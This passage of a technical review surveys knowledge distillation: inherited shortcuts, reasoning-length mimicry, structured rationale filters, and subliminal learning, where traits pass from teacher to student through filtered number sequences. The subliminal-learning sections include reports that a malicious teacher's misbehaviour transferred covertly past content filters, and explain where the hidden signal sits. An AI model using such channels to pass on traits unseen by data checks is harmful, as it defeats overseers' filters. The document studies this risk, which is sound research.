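They then compare the three values and give the sentence the first label that fits:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities lie within 0.1 of each other |
| Teacher | The teacher's probability is clearly higher than the original student's |
| Student | The original student's probability is clearly higher than the teacher's |
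| Boosted | Teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled student differs, usually upwards |

For example, a sentence with a probability of 0.7 under the teacher, 0.3 under the original student and 0.8 under the distilled student is a teacher sentence. If the original student had also given it 0.7 and the distilled student 0.9, it would be a boosted sentence.

Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. In the two smaller models, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. Distillation can therefore strengthen patterns that the student already had, including unhelpful ones. In the largest of the three models, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of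 correct responses.

As a check, Liu and colleagues analysed a student of DeepSeek-R1 as if its teacher had been gpt-oss-120b. Teacher sentences became the rarest kind, so the method can distinguish between these two teachers. But it can also attribute sentences to the teacher for the wrong reason. In a student built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it classified nearly all sentences after about 4,000 tokens as teacher sentences. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can only handle about 4,000 tokens, so it may have assigned low probabilities to any sentence beyond that point, whatever its source.

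The boosted sentences matter most for shortcuts. If the teacher and the original student both tend to argue from word overlap, and distillation makes the student do so more often, the method labels the argument as boosted. The student could still have inherited this increase from the teacher, but showing that would require a control student trained on a clean teacher's text.

### Copying length without the policy behind it

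A student can also match the teacher's average behaviour without learning how that behaviour varies from problem to problem. Hu, Peng and colleagues found this for reasoning length in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (January 2026). They studied 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, six of its students and six instruction-tuned controls of the same sizes. The models solved problems from six tasks, ranging from arithmetic to everyday causal judgements, for which human reaction times were available.

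Earlier research found that thinking models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues measured this by correlating the logarithm of a model's reasoning length with the logarithm of human reaction time. The correlation averaged 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the controls and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall, but they did not adjust the length to the problem in the same way.

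Human reaction times are only an indirect test of whether a student has learned its teacher's policy. Hu and colleagues also compared the length of the models' responses with the teacher's, problem by problem. The correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the controls, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). After training on the teacher's chains, the students were no better than the controls at writing more on the problems where the teacher wrote more.

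Hu and colleagues explain this with a "Linear Inflation Law", by which a student multiplies its original length by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. They divided each model's average reasoning length by its accuracy, which gives the number of tokens per correct answer, and fitted a straight line through the origin:

$$\frac{\text{length}_{\text{student}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{student}}} \approx 2.44 \times \frac{\text{length}_{\text{control}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}}$$

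A fit to averages can't show that each chain grew by the same factor. If each had, the correlation with reaction times would not have weakened, because a constant factor adds the same amount to the logarithm of every length and so leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must also have distributed their words differently across the problems.

The controls also differ from the students as they were before distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its control is the instruction-tuned version of that model. Hu and colleagues chose such controls so that differences in following instructions would not distort the comparison. Because of this mismatch, their claim that distillation pushed students below their earlier level is uncertain, but the gap between students and teacher does not depend on the controls.

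A general habit, such as writing at length or not backtracking, may be easier to pass on than a rule about when to apply it. A shortcut is also a conditional rule, because it links an answer to a cue in the input. Students can learn such rules if the data is consistent enough, as Zhang and Pavlick's biased students did when every entailment had full word overlap. But a student that sounds like its teacher may not have learned the teacher's shortcuts, and only a test with a misleading cue can show whether it has.

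## Programs, query plans and templates as filters

A developer who suspects that a teacher reasons badly can restrict the form of its text, for example by asking for a runnable program instead of prose. When Gemini-Pro concluded that the professor had recommended the bankers, its whole argument was that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". A template with one field for the subject of the verb and another for its object has no place for that sentence. A program is stricter still, because a computer works out the result and the teacher cannot simply assert it. *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL* (Thaker and Bresler, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that free-form chains of thought often teach small students spurious correlations, and gives this as one reason to use structured ones.

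In experiments so far, structured text usually makes students more accurate, but much of the gain seems to come from cleaner output or longer rationales rather than from filtering out shortcuts. None of the three systems below comes with a test that measures shortcuts separately from accuracy.

### What a constraint can reject

| Constraint | What it can reject | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
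| Format check | Text with missing or misnamed parts | Any argument written in the right fields |
| Running the program | Code that crashes or returns a wrong result | An invalid rule that happens to give the right result |
| Required plan | Rationales that skip or reorder the planned steps | A bad inference inside a step, or a plan that is itself a shortcut |
| Formal representation of meaning | Conclusions that contradict the recorded facts | A judgement based on how much two representations overlap |

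Prompting for a structure filters out nothing unless the developer also checks the teacher's text and discards whatever doesn't comply. In the two newer systems below, the prompt requires a plan, but the developers did not check that the reasoning follows it.

### A program that passes for the wrong reason

*PaD* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes program-aided distillation, an early system of this kind in which the teacher writes Python. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the questions from GSM8K's training set, but not their answers, along with four worked examples, and asked it to write a program to solve each question. They ran the programs and discarded those that crashed or returned a wrong number, which left about 5,900 programs for 7,400 questions. Fewer than a tenth of the raw programs had invalid syntax and about a quarter failed overall, so most of the rejected ones ran but gave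 a wrong number.

The students were three sizes of CodeT5, a small model pretrained on code. In the table, the number before each arrow is a student's accuracy after training on the teacher's chains of thought, and the number after it is the accuracy after training on the same teacher's programs.

| Student's parameters | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 9.7% → 13.0% | 14.1% → 21.3% | 12.3% → 26.5% |
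| 220 million | 11.0% → 15.7% | 14.9% → 33.2% | 14.8% → 25.0% |
| 770 million | 13.5% → 21.7% | 18.6% → 36.7% | 17.3% → 34.3% |

Students trained to write programs outperformed those trained to write prose in every comparison, but the filter may not be the reason. Students that write programs leave the arithmetic to the interpreter instead of doing it themselves. CodeT5's pretraining also favours code. Isolating the filter's effect would require a comparison with a student trained on all the programs, including the failed ones.

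Zhu and colleagues assume that a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer, so that running a program exposes any faulty reasoning. Yet their paper opens with a chain of thought that reaches the right answer through faulty steps, and a program can do the same. One of the sample questions in their prompt says that James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 metres each, and asks for his weekly total. Suppose the teacher follows the rule "multiply all the numbers in the question":

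```python
def solution():
    numbers = [3, 3, 60]
    result = 1
    for n in numbers:
        result = result * n
    return result   # 540, which is correct
```

The program for the question about James passes. The same rule fails on another sample question, in which ducks lay 16 eggs a day and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns $18 a day, but multiplying the numbers gives 384, so the interpreter would reject that program and keep the first one. This limits the damage, because every remaining program gives the right answer to its own question. But a student could still learn to multiply whatever numbers it finds in questions that resemble the one about James.

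Reading the program more carefully might not reveal the shortcut. A sound solution multiplies sprints per session, sessions per week and metres per sprint. These are the only numbers in the question, so a rule that multiplies every number does the same calculation. If the teacher gives its variables sensible names, nobody can tell which rule produced the program. Changing the numbers doesn't help either, because the two rules agree for any three numbers. They give different answers only when the wording changes. For example, if the question adds that James's coach is 45, multiplying every number gives 24,300 instead of 540.

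Of the three test sets, SVAMP comes closest to such a check, because its problems vary in structure. Programs raised accuracy on it by 7, 18 and 18 points for the three students, compared with 14, 10 and 17 points on MultiArith, an ordinary set of word problems. The gains on SVAMP were not consistently larger, and total accuracy doesn't show which rule a student used. Zhu and colleagues also trained their students to repair faulty programs, but they made the faults by renaming variables or misplacing statements, so the students practiced on programs that crash rather than ones that run with an invalid rule.

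Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into programs, call a program "spurious" if it returns the right answer for the wrong reason. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) describes these programs as the main challenge for systems that learn from answers alone. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) gives an example with an Olympic medal table. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals. The answer is 5, but a program that looks up Japan's rank also returns 5.

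Their remedy is to collect many programs that give the right answer, run them all on other tables and discard those whose results differ most from the majority. On a set of true-or-false statements about pictures of coloured shapes, this gave each of two parsers a gain of about 1.2 points in the share of statements judged correctly for all four pictures. Voting can remove an accidental lookup like Japan's rank, but it is less useful against a teacher's habitual shortcut, because most of the programs may well use it. Gupta and colleagues favour programs that translate the same phrase in the same way across related sentences. This is closer to what is needed for the sprint question, because it compares different wordings. Combined with a redesigned programming language, their method beat the previous best result on the same dataset by 10 points.

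Running a program is a weak check when there are few possible outputs. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) makes this point about true-or-false statements, where a wrong program easily returns the right value. NLI has only three labels, and its best-known shortcut fits in one line of code:

```python
all(word in premise_words for word in hypothesis_words)
```

The interpreter would accept this program whenever a fully overlapping pair is an entailment, as most are in MultiNLI. Passing a test also guarantees little about the reasoning written alongside a program. In the one-bit experiment, chains that ended in fully tested code still lowered the student's scores.

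### Query plans

Thaker and Bresler tested requiring a plan in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. In their system, Struct-SQL, the teacher writes a query execution plan before the query. Databases use such plans to determine which tables to open, which rows to skip and how to combine the results. For a question about the most popular film, the steps are to open the table of films, find the row with the highest popularity, return to that row for the title, release year and director, and output them.

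The teacher was GPT-4o, and the main student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. One copy of the student learned from 1,000 plans and their queries, and another from 1,000 free-form rationales and their queries, all written by the same teacher. For both sets, the researchers kept only queries that ran and returned the right result. They tested the students on BIRD mini-dev, a benchmark of 500 questions. In the last row below, the figure for the student that learned from plans is calculated by subtraction.

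| Result on BIRD mini-dev | Free-form rationales | Query plans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.9% | 45.0% |
| No query at all | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Query that cannot run | 21.2% | 16.8% |
| Query that runs but returns the wrong result | 39.8% | 37.8% |

Missing and unrunnable queries account for about 6 of the 8 points gained. The most common fault among the unrunnable ones, a reference to a column that doesn't exist, fell from 19.0% to 15.8%. These improvements have little to do with shortcuts. A model that picks a column because its name resembles a word in the question can still write a valid query, so its mistake would appear in the last row, which fell by only about 2 points. Within that row, empty results became rarer (from 10.6% to 7.6%) and wrong values slightly more common (from 18.2% to 19.6%). The true effect on reasoning may be somewhat larger, since some queries that would have crashed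 may now run and return a wrong result.

The plans did not help on queries that join several tables, where the free-form student did better. The free-form student also got 28 of the 102 hardest questions right, compared with 26 for the other student, though a difference of two questions could easily be due to chance.

Length may explain part of the overall gain. At test time, the student that learned from plans wrote an average of 362 tokens per question, compared with 99 for the free-form student. Training a student on free-form rationales as long as the plans would separate the effect of structure from the effect of length. The gain also appeared with a second student, Mistral-7B, though it was smaller (from 25.1% to 29.3%).

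Like the interpreter in program-aided distillation, the filter on the training data can accept wrong code that gives the right result. If every customer in a database is an adult, a query that omits the condition "over 18" still returns the right rows and passes. Running the query on a second database that includes children would reveal the error. Thaker and Bresler used only the original databases, and their error categories don't distinguish a misread question from a learned shortcut.

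### A bank of solution paths

In *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a student learns less when its teacher solves similar problems in different ways. Their system, D-RPC, therefore restricts the teacher's choice of method. In their example, an unrestricted teacher solves a question about speed with the steps "FindSpeed" and "MultiplyDistance", and a similar question about factory output with "SetUpProportion" and "CrossMultiply". With D-RPC, the teacher solves both with "ComputeUnitRate" and then "MultiplyByCount".

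The teacher, GPT-5.1, first labels each training question with a category and an intent, such as "arithmetic" and "unit-rate computation". It then solves 5% of the questions, and the researchers group the solutions by intent to form a bank of paths. For each training question, a program retrieves the paths whose wording is most similar to the question's. The teacher picks one, or adapts one if none fits, and writes a detailed rationale under the path's headings. If the teacher creates a new path and answers correctly, the path can be added to the bank. The student learns to write the path, the rationale and the answer.

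The size of the bank involves a trade-off. For a question $q$, the uncertainty about the teacher's text splits into uncertainty about the path $s$, the rationale $r$ and the answer $a$:

$$H(s, r, a \mid q) = H(s \mid q) + H(r \mid q, s) + H(a \mid q, s, r)$$

With $K$ paths in the bank, the first term can be at most $\log K$. A smaller bank therefore makes the teacher's text more predictable and should make it easier to learn. But if the bank is too small, some questions have no suitable path, and the teacher has to use one that doesn't fit. Yang and colleagues add a term for this loss of coverage to their bound on the student's error and expect a medium-sized bank to work best.

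On GSM8K, accuracy was 83.2% with 49 paths, 84.3% with 75 and 82.9% with 145. This fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because repeated runs with the same random seed varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The teacher also doesn't keep strictly to the bank. For AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the reported bank size is 42 paths, but the rationales contain 435 different sequences of steps. Some of the extra paths may have been added to the bank later, and others must exist because the teacher was free to adapt paths.

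The more informative experiments keep D-RPC's prompt and output format but change the paths. In the table, "reuse" is the share of the teacher's AQUA rationales that repeat a path already in use.

| Training text | Reuse | AQUA, Llama 8B | AQUA, Qwen 1.7B | MATH, Llama 8B | MATH, Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chains of thought | – | 64.0% | 59.9% | 41.6% | 49.2% |
| D-RPC's format without any paths | 53% | 66.5% | 72.2% | 48.9% | 60.1% |
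| Paths drawn at random from the bank | 83% | 65.8% | 73.9% | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| Full D-RPC | 96% | 67.5% | 74.8% | 48.8% | 59.7% |
| Full D-RPC, wrong answers removed | 95% | 65.8% | 74.3% | 48.8% | 60.4% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the format alone accounts for the whole improvement. On AQUA, it accounts for most of it for the Qwen student and more than half for the Llama student. Choosing the right path adds at most 2.5 points, so the consistency that motivates the method seems to matter little. The format's advantage may again come from length, since the prompt for ordinary chains allows at most six sentences, while D-RPC's calls for as many small steps as necessary.

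D-RPC adds a new path to the bank only if the answer is correct, but it keeps every rationale for training, including those with wrong answers. The share with wrong answers ranges from 1.6% on a set of science questions to 25.2% on MATH. By the paper's counts, 438 of the 10,000 MATH examples have no rationale, which a format check would have caught. Removing the examples with wrong answers made no clear difference to accuracy, and training on wrong solutions also did little harm in the experiments with corrupted chains. But keeping wrong answers gives up an easy check for shortcuts, since a wrong answer is often the only visible sign of a bad argument.

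A bank could even make a shortcut more regular. Suppose three shirts dry in the sun in two hours, and a question asks how long nine shirts take. Because the wording resembles a rate problem, the program might retrieve the unit-rate path and get six hours instead of two. A teacher answering freely might make this mistake occasionally, but a bank could repeat it across a whole family of questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that students can inherit a teacher's biases, but their five benchmarks measure only accuracy. Testing on pairs of questions with similar wording but different solutions would show whether the bank helps or hurts.

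### A graph of the sentence's meaning

The most promising constraint against word overlap is a notation that records who did what to whom. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tried one called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. AMR represents a sentence as a graph, with a node for each concept and labelled links showing the concepts' roles. In the graph of "The scientist advised the judge", the node for advising links to the scientist as the giver of the advice and to the judge as the receiver.

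Min and colleagues tested whether a formal representation stops a model from relying on overlap. They trained BERT on MultiNLI with text, graphs or both, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. An automatic parser added the graphs to the model's input. The experiment had no teacher, so it is not distillation.

The table adds the reliance gap, which is a model's accuracy on HANS items where the heuristics are right minus its accuracy on those where they are wrong. The heuristics always predict entailment and are right on half the items, so a model that predicts entailment for a share $e$ of all items has a gap of $2e - 1$.

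| Input | MultiNLI | HANS | Entailment predicted on HANS | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84% | 52% | 94.7% | 89 points |
| Graph | 74% | 51% | 98.3% | 97 points |
| Text and graph, with the graph written out | 83% | 47% | 13.4% | −73 points |
| Text and graph, with a separate network for the graph | 84% | 49% | 13.1% | −74 points |

(For the graph alone on MultiNLI, the paper's text has 84%, but its tables have 74%.)

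With the graph alone, the model relied on overlap even more than with the text. Min and colleagues suggest that it matched nodes where the text model had matched words. The graphs of "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their nodes, and only the links show that the roles have changed. When given both the text and the graph, the model instead rejected nearly every inference, even the one from "Clearly the bankers waited" to "The bankers waited". Accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout, so the model had switched from one blanket answer to another without learning to compare the roles.

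When GPT-4o received the graphs in its prompt, without any training, its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which made the model output "no" more often. This helps on HANS, where the model's errors with text alone are mostly wrong "yes" answers, but lowers accuracy elsewhere.

A graph could still serve as a filter if a program compared the roles and rejected any rationale that mixed them up. Min and colleagues left the comparison to the model, which could treat the graph as a loose collection of nodes. A strict comparison would also have to handle paraphrase. In one of their examples, the graphs of "everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found" look very different, so a naive filter would reject a valid inference.

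### When the format becomes an artifact

Structured rationales resemble one another more than free prose does, which raises the concern that students can overfit to patterns found only in model-written data. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this risk in general and recommends mixing in real examples.

A format is an artifact in the sense that applies to SNLI when it varies with the label. Headings that appear in every example don't help predict the label. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) describes a task of picking out claims worth checking, where the generated examples all belong to one class. A classifier can then learn to distinguish generated text from human text without learning what makes a claim worth checking.

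D-RPC's paths could have a similar effect. In one of its examples, the teacher labels the question of whether Einstein ever visited the Moon as a check of "temporal feasibility". If the answer to most questions with this label is "no", a student could guess the answer from the path's name before reasoning. A partial-input baseline given only the path names would be an easy way to test for this. Program-aided distillation is less prone to this problem because its programs use the same syntax regardless of the number they return.

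A student can also come to depend on its training format. When Thaker and Bresler gave their free-form student the prompt for query plans, its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 29.2%, even though the prompt included examples of plans. Min and colleagues' text-only model fell from 84% to 47% on MultiNLI when a graph appeared in its input. Both models had trained on ordinary text, so the problem applies to any change of format and is not specific to structured data.

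### A constraint on the teacher's weights

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* that a "structural constraint" preserves a teacher's reasoning and its student's general ability. They use the term for limits on how training can change the teacher's weights, not for a required form for the teacher's text. But their experiment also includes a format check, and the results show that such a check can guarantee little.

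The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and answers that included no reasoning. Each copy then served as a teacher, writing its own chains of thought. Training updated all the layers of one copy and only 20 selected layers of another. A third used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The researchers kept only chains with a correct answer and exactly one properly marked block of reasoning, which they call complete. They then trained a fresh Qwen3-8B on an equal number of chains from each teacher, with identical settings.

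| Teacher's training | Complete chains | Words per complete chain | Student: trained tasks | Student: other chemistry | Student: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 2,476 | 21.1 | 59.3 | 42.0 |
| Selected layers | 92.5% | 2,334 | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |
| LoRA | 41.4% | 1,378 | 29.8 | 59.3 | 34.9 |
| All layers | 8.9% | 233 | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |

The format check discarded most of the chains from the teacher with all layers updated. Its student trained only on the remaining chains, which were well formed and had correct answers, yet it scored 17 points lower on other subjects than the untrained teacher's student. Since the students started from the same model, the loss must come from the selected training examples. The wording of the chains may not be the only cause, because the filter kept chains for different questions from each teacher, so the four training sets may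 cover different questions.

The pattern also held across model families. With teachers built on Intern-S1-mini, a science model, the Qwen student scored 25.9 on other subjects when all of its teacher's layers had been updated and 37.5 when only selected layers had. Across chemistry, physics and translation, students' scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their teachers' scores. That figure overstates the link because some benchmarks are easy for every model, but a test that reshuffled the teachers within each subject still gave p = 0.009.

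Tu and colleagues describe the 233-word chains as a collapse into shortcut reasoning. But they measured only completeness and length, and a short chain may be sound. The student trained on these chains was also the best of the four on the tasks it had trained for.

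## A teacher's preferences passed on through number sequences

A student trained on its teacher's output can come to share the teacher's favourite animal, even when a strict format check lets the teacher write nothing but number sequences. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in a 2025 paper that has since appeared in *Nature*. In their best-known experiment, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the teacher had instructions to love owls, and its students chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

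### The experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher is a chat model with a system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation. To make the teacher favour cats, the researchers begin the prompt with "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The student is a second copy of the same model, without the teacher's system prompt, and trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

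Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They found it for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They also trained students on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, these students were more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

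The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or mathematical chains of thought. Number sequences gave the strongest results. With code and chains of thought, the effect's strength varied between animals. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* mentions a case in which a malicious teacher's chains of thought passed on its misbehaviour.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested to Scientific American that the filter might have missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at telling which ones go with which trait. Stronger evidence against this suspicion comes from students built on a different base model. A hint that any reader could understand should influence them too, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1's numbers did not pass the preference on to a Qwen model.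 Shuffling the numbers within the replies also destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

A student from another model family might fail to pick up a teacher's skill just because it is a poor learner, so Dubiński and colleagues tested for this. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. A Nemotron student trained on those answers counted 9.5% of test items correctly, compared with 9.3% for one trained on answers from Qwen without the letter-counting training. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but did not learn it from Qwen's unrelated answers.

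The design also allows a nearly ideal control. The clean teacher can be the same model without the animal in its prompt, so the two teachers differ only by a few sentences in their prompts. Most later studies include students of such a teacher, which rules out the possibility that training on numbers alone makes a model prefer cats.

### Why imitation on any input can help

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of imitating the teacher, on any inputs, does not move the student away from the teacher. The argument takes only a few lines. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small training step on its own loss $L$, for example one that is low when the model names the owl:

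$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon \nabla L$$

Now give both models an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each output on this input changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $-\varepsilon J \nabla L$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta_S \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J\, \nabla L$$

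and the effect on the teacher's own loss is

$$\nabla L^{\top} \Delta\theta_S \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, \lVert J \nabla L \rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitation on numbers lowers the owl loss or leaves it unchanged. The loss stays the same only if the teacher's training had no effect on its outputs for that input. Intuitively, training on owls shifts weights that also affect how the model continues lists of numbers. The student starts with the same weights, so when it adjusts them to match the teacher's numbers, it partly repeats the teacher's change.

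The shared start matters because the proof uses the same $J$ for both models. The proof also assumes that both steps are small and that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs instead of sampled text. It doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher whose preference comes from a system prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a similar derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and point out that the inequality no longer holds exactly once training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the multi-step case in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on the ten, and the student learned only to copy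 the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, where chance is about 10%. The direction that improved its copying and the direction that improved its digit recognition were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, though it was slightly positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at every step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of the digits, so this small but persistent alignment accounts for nearly all of the effect in this network.

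### How much of the starting point must match?

The digit student performs at chance when its random starting weights are completely different from the teacher's. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that only some of the starting weights have to match. They gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers but kept the output layers the same as the teacher's. With enough extra outputs, the student still learned to recognise digits, even with a different type of network. New weights in the layer that names the digits always reduced its accuracy to chance, because nothing in its training could correct that layer.

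This result is hard to apply to a language model, which uses a single output layer for both numbers and animal names. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) therefore tested small Pythia language models with 160 million parameters each. Some began pretraining with the same random weights, and others read the same data in the same order. In the next table, a student is successful if it gives the target animal a higher probability than every control student does. The gains are medians among the successful students only, so they overstate the typical effect.

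| What teacher and student have in common | Successful students | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| First weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not first weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Each "successful" share is well above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but most of the effect disappears without it. Even the second row does not match the theorem's setting, because the theorem concerns the weights at the start of distillation, and two models with the same initial weights have already diverged by then.

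### Where the signal sits

Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. For example, if a cat teacher would follow "412, 5" with a 3 and an owl teacher would follow it with an 8, the next digit carries information about the animal. According to Brockers and colleagues, about 5% of tokens carry most of the signal, and Nief and colleagues report that leaving such tokens out of the training loss removes the effect. Zur and colleagues had proposed that animals and numbers become entangled in a model's output layer, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, such as 087. But Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference from data without the entangled numbers.

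Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a handful of digits could teach a student about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a model's internal activations $h$, pushes its behaviour towards some trait. They computed one for the teacher by averaging the difference that the system prompt makes over many inputs $x$:

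$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

A second vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, measures how training changed the student's activations. It became closely aligned with the first vector during training, while students of a neutral teacher showed almost no alignment.

When they also removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from a teacher that still had its system prompt, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, its numbers did pass on the preference. Undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the student's preference. On this account, the vector affects both what the model writes about cats and how it continues number sequences, the latter in ways specific to that model. The filter removes all signs of the effect on writing about cats but leaves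 the effect on the numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, and so also acquires the preference for cats.

The account predicts that a preference will pass on more strongly when adding the animal's vector has a larger effect on the untrained model. This mostly held across 16 animals (correlation 0.75), and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not pass on at all. However, Tang and colleagues found in Pythia that a similar correlation disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference. A strong preference might produce both an effective vector and a strong signal.

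Tang and colleagues also found a much simpler signal, a skew in how often numbers occur. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced every number in an untrained model's replies with a random draw from those frequencies. Students trained on the resulting sequences kept 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in another small model, OLMo-1B. Much of the signal in Pythia is therefore this skew, which is similar to the give-away words in inference data. In earlier tests on chat models, comparable manipulations removed most of the effect, so the signal may differ between kinds of model.

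### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in open models is a side effect of LoRA. In this cheap form of fine-tuning, the addition to each weight matrix $W_0$ is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can use, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. In the experiments, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, but it never appeared for dolphins. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the effect disappeared.

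The rise at low ranks turned out to come from the learning rate. In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that low ranks need a higher rate than the one Nief and colleagues had used throughout, which had barely changed the students with the lowest ranks. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference without making the student incoherent.

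With 500,000 different sequences, Feng and colleagues got strong transfer from full fine-tuning as well as from every rank they tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences for 40 passes was much less effective at high ranks. They suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the sequences, while constraining the weights or using many different examples makes it easier to learn what the sequences have in common. Consistent with this, penalising large weight changes also strengthened the effect.

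Nief and colleagues' second finding is that the student shows its preference mainly under the system prompt it had during training. This finding still holds, and it limits how much the effect matters in practice. The table gives the share of answers that contain "wolf" for rank-32 students of a teacher that prefers wolves.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
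|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty prompt | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

Within each column, the mismatched students score about the same, so the 19.9% in the top row is probably just how often the model names wolves under a ChatGPT prompt. Most of the cat and eagle preferences came back when the researchers switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, but little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. A test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a preference the student has.

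The wording of the question can also hide an inherited preference. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, even though they mentioned their teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. Simple text matching can also overcount the preference, since a search for "wolf" matches "wolfhound".

It is still unclear what happened in the commercial models, where the effect was most consistent. OpenAI does not disclose the training method behind its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't check whether it uses LoRA, or at what rank. The effect is less consistent in open models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

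### Paraphrases that keep the meaning fixed

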